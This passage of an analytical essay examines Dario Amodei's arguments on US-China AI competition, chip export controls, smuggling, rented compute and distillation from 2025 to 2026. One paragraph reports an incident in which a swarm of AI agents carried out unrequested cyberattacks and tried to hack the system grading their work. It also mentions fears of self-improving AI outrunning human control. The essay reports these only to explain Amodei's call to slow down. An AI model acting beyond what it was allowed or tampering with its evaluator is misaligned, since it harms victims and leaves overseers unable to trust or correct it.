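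Ding took the new date of 2028 as a sign that the forecast had slipped. It may not have, since Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which could still mean 2027. The feared outcome has changed more than the date. In January 2025 Amodei warned that China could get millions of chips. In the 2028 scenario China makes few good chips but keeps up by smuggling them, renting them in foreign data centres and training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic also concedes that having the best models is not enough, because a country slightly behind could gain the advantage by adopting AI faster. This partly agrees with Ding's view, although Anthropic still expects armed forces to deploy new capabilities within weeks.

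A lead of 12 to 24 months fits the chip figures. With an eleventh of the compute, and costs falling fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, China would trail by about 21 months. But if costs fall 16-fold a year, MIRI's lower estimate for developers who are catching up, China would trail by only about ten months.

Ding also objects that more than two worlds are possible. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its customers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the two countries' AI industries are not as separate as the scenarios require. Amodei himself wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead falls between the two scenarios, which supports Ding's objection.

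### What the lead is for since September 2026

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, which he had hoped would make an American lead last but now feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

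Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
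- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard's summary of the essay, democracies can now slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei therefore still asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believes his measures would widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

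The link between a lead and safety had some precedent. In February 2025, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could fear a race and also support export controls. He answered that the two "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the US and China being equally matched. But the 2025 essay is about military and economic power, and doesn't mention safety as a use for the lead.

Bauschard sees a contradiction in the new position because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but, in his view, assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. Amodei is more careful in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks" and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

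The lead may also be too short for its new purpose, which is a harder problem. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of 6 to 12 months can't provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the US would probably have to reach an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the US was serious. His model also suggests that a single company can do little, since Anthropic's six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is closer to Amodei and agrees that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

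Beijing rejected the September essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The foreign ministry asked for cooperation instead of fear-mongering and confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said in the same article that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations.

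Anthropic does have that interest, but it doesn't affect whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made a more substantial objection, that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI down but also wants to hold China back. Anthropic argues in the May paper that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. Ding expects tighter chip controls to make cooperation harder. Beijing's first response, a public rebuke, fits Ding's expectation better, but it is weak evidence of what the government would accept in private talks.

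## Whether export controls were working and mattered more after DeepSeek

Amodei uses his forecast of two possible worlds to argue for keeping millions of chips out of China. He thinks DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for that policy.

### Why cheaper training could strengthen the case

Amodei argues that efficient training makes export controls matter more, whereas many commentators reasoned that restricting chips is pointless if a good model needs few of them. He says companies spend what they save on smarter models, so an efficient training method makes every chip more useful, in China as well as in the US. DeepSeek would therefore be a far stronger competitor with a million chips than with 50,000.

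This works if the aim is to stay ahead, but less well if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a certain level. Suppose a model takes a million chips to train today. If costs fall fourfold a year, the same model will take 62,500 chips in two years, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. Controls can delay China but not stop it, and Amodei seems to accept that. When ChinaTalk asked him in February 2025 how the theft of models would affect the American lead, he answered that a lead of more than two years "isn't feasible".

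He also says that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. At $20,000 a chip, those sums buy 50,000 and 500,000 chips. He adds that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle. But he treats smuggling as a single operation. Ten groups that each hide $1 billion of trade would bring in 500,000 chips between them.

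### What DeepSeek's own chips show

Amodei's main evidence that the controls worked is the mix of chips DeepSeek reportedly had. The table combines SemiAnalysis's estimates with RAND's figure for the H20, on the assumption that all chips other than H100s and H800s were H20s.

| Chip | Number | Legal to sell to China? | Computing power, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 10,000 | No | 10,000 |
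| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | about 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 | about 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | | about 24,500 |

Amodei argues that without the controls DeepSeek would probably have owned only H100s. The H800s fit his view that the US was closing loopholes, since it did ban them, though a year late. The H20 was still allowed, and he wanted the US to ban it too. He told ChinaTalk that the H20 mattered despite being weak at training, because a model has to generate a great many answers during reinforcement learning and the H20 is good at running models. He would not have restricted games consoles.

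Amodei writes that the controls are "actually working", but also that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the second is true, the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much. His answer is that the controls will matter more at larger scale, and in a footnote he expects them to make the gap in chips "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. The forecast is reasonable, but DeepSeek's chips in January 2025 are not evidence for it.

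The table suggests that the export controls constrained DeepSeek more than Amodei allowed. He compares DeepSeek's 50,000 chips with two to three times as many at a major American company. If the American chips were all H100s, that company had four to six times DeepSeek's computing power.

### Four objections

The Brookings commentary argues that engineers who cannot "brute-force their way" to good models learn to use chips efficiently, while Americans with plenty of chips feel less pressure to do so. It also describes two older weaknesses in the controls, a black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power in another country. Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

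DeepSeek's engineering partly supports Brookings. The schedule that hid communication delays was most useful on the H800, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the export rules. But a mixture-of-experts design saves money for any developer, and OpenAI used one in gpt-oss without facing a chip shortage. If V3 was roughly on trend, scarcity did not make DeepSeek improve much faster than its richer competitors. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, described the chip bans as a problem for his company. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can apply them to far more chips.

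A Chinese AI engineer raised a different objection in a rebuttal that circulated widely in China, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek's costs were predictable, and says any team with enough money and skill could have reached that level in 2024 or 2025; DeepSeek "just happened to be the first". For the engineer, this is why controls cannot decide the race. AI advances through published papers, shared code and common engineering practice, which makes it more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons. The engineer argues that export controls may delay some breakthroughs, but that money, supply chains and Chinese hardware will eventually overcome them.

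Amodei and the engineer disagree less than the tone suggests. Both expect a delay, but they differ over whether it matters. The rebuttal is strongest on knowledge, which is very easy to copy. It contains much less about how China would get a million chips by 2027.

Nvidia objects that every chip the US refuses to sell creates demand for Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips.

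Amodei conceded much of this to ChinaTalk, saying that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He called that span "almost irrelevant" because he expected the contest to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. His answer therefore depends on those dates. If powerful AI arrives in the late 2030s instead, the controls may have helped build the industry that supplies China with the chips for it.

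The last objection is that Amodei argues from commercial interest. One engineer quoted by Geopolitechs listed him with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang as executives who had stopped talking about technology and started "picking sides". Another wrote that blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine brighter. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but Nvidia gains from selling to China, and Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. These interests are good reasons to check everyone's numbers, but they don't settle whether controls can keep a million chips out of China. There is now almost two years of evidence on that question.

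### US chip policy from 2025 to 2026

American policy moved towards Amodei's advice, then sharply away from it, and partly back.

- In April 2025 Nvidia announced that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped the sales.
- In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the diffusion framework. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may then have bought Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, without the required licences, as Quartz (2026) reported.
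- In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to license the H20 after all. In August it agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue.
- In December 2025 Donald Trump approved sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The formal rule followed in January 2026.
- On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are located. The requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.
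- On 19 November 2026 a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China was the largest departure from Amodei's advice. He had wanted to ban the H20, and the H200 has nearly seven times its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their chips as a result, and an American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the US. The government would also take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

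A cap of this kind limits China's share of the chips, but not how many it gets. If Nvidia ships two million H200s to American customers, it can ship a million to China. That would keep the US ahead, but China would still get the million chips that Amodei wanted the controls to block.

Amodei's claim is about "well-enforced" controls, but enforcement was also uneven. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. The department had also held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. The House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Another bill, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's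 *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), would give Congress oversight of chip sales.

### How Chinese companies get computing power

Licensed sales could have supplied the most chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon lists both as companies with military backing.

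Few of these chips reached China. A Commerce official told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). This was partly because Beijing approved imports case by case. James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was thought to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

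In 2026 Washington approved the sale of nearly a million chips to China, and China's own import policy helped to keep them out. This complicates Amodei's claim that well-enforced export controls are the "only thing" that can keep millions of chips from China. It also complicates Nvidia's argument, because Beijing was protecting its chipmakers from American competition even when the US was willing to sell.

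In the largest known smuggling case, US prosecutors allege a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro, which is between the $1 billion Amodei said could be hidden and the $10 billion he said hardly could. At $20,000 a chip, that would be fewer than 125,000 chips, because a server costs more than the chips inside it. Prosecutors did find the scheme, which supports Amodei's view that large-scale smuggling is hard to hide, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

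A second suspected channel is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict those sales. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Huang later admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known, Gioino reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

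Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is often legal. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that this worried him less than chip exports, because the US could cut off access to rented chips at once, while a company that owns chips can train "model after model". He added that a company would keep any model it had already trained, even after losing access, and that the US would eventually have to stop such renting, at least at scale.

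Twenty-one months later, the US government began requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek used almost three times as many chips to train V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

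Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi K3 model, releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If they are right, access to American chips limits how fast at least one leading Chinese developer can progress, as Amodei argued.

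Domestic chips cannot yet replace the rented ones. James reports that Chinese chips dominate the home market, but that doesn't mean there are enough of them to meet demand. According to the analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. So far this supports Amodei's prediction that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon".

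### The gap between American and Chinese models

The American lead has nearly disappeared by the most optimistic measure from a Chinese source, though it should have grown if the controls worked as Amodei expected. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% in performance in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated that China was two to three months behind, while Amodei wrote in November that the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

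These estimates measure different things. The 3% is a difference in scores. It cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and it shrinks on any test as the best models approach full marks. Zhang and Amodei give expert judgements, and each has an interest in the answer. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind under tighter restrictions.

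Even the larger estimates are a problem for Amodei's prediction that few companies would keep up once reinforcement learning became expensive. More Chinese companies are near the frontier than in January 2025. China Daily reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot close to the best in the world, and some of them above DeepSeek's.

In July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese competitors were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and finds that Chinese organisations use American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

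The dispute is about how much distillation matters and whether it is wrong. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, but Reuters notes that it is not illegal and common elsewhere. An intellectual property lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs doubted that copyright law covers it. People in the same discussion cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found heavy distillation in most leading models, apart from Claude and Gemini. The engineer who wrote the rebuttal argued that DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without data from OpenAI.

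The best evidence that distillation matters comes from Z.ai, which planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. New limits on computing power may delay the model further. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.

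If distillation explains much of the catching up, Amodei was partly right about the second stage of training. It did become expensive, but a company could avoid some of the expense by training on the output of another company's model. Chip controls do little to prevent this. Distillation also complicates his plan for sharing AI's benefits. He suggested to ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to China for work such as drug development and block military requests, but customers doing permitted work could still collect the models' answers and use them for training.

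Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps developers follow the leader more than overtake it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and spying. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would then have fewer new American models to learn from and would depend more on their own computing power, where they are furthest behind.
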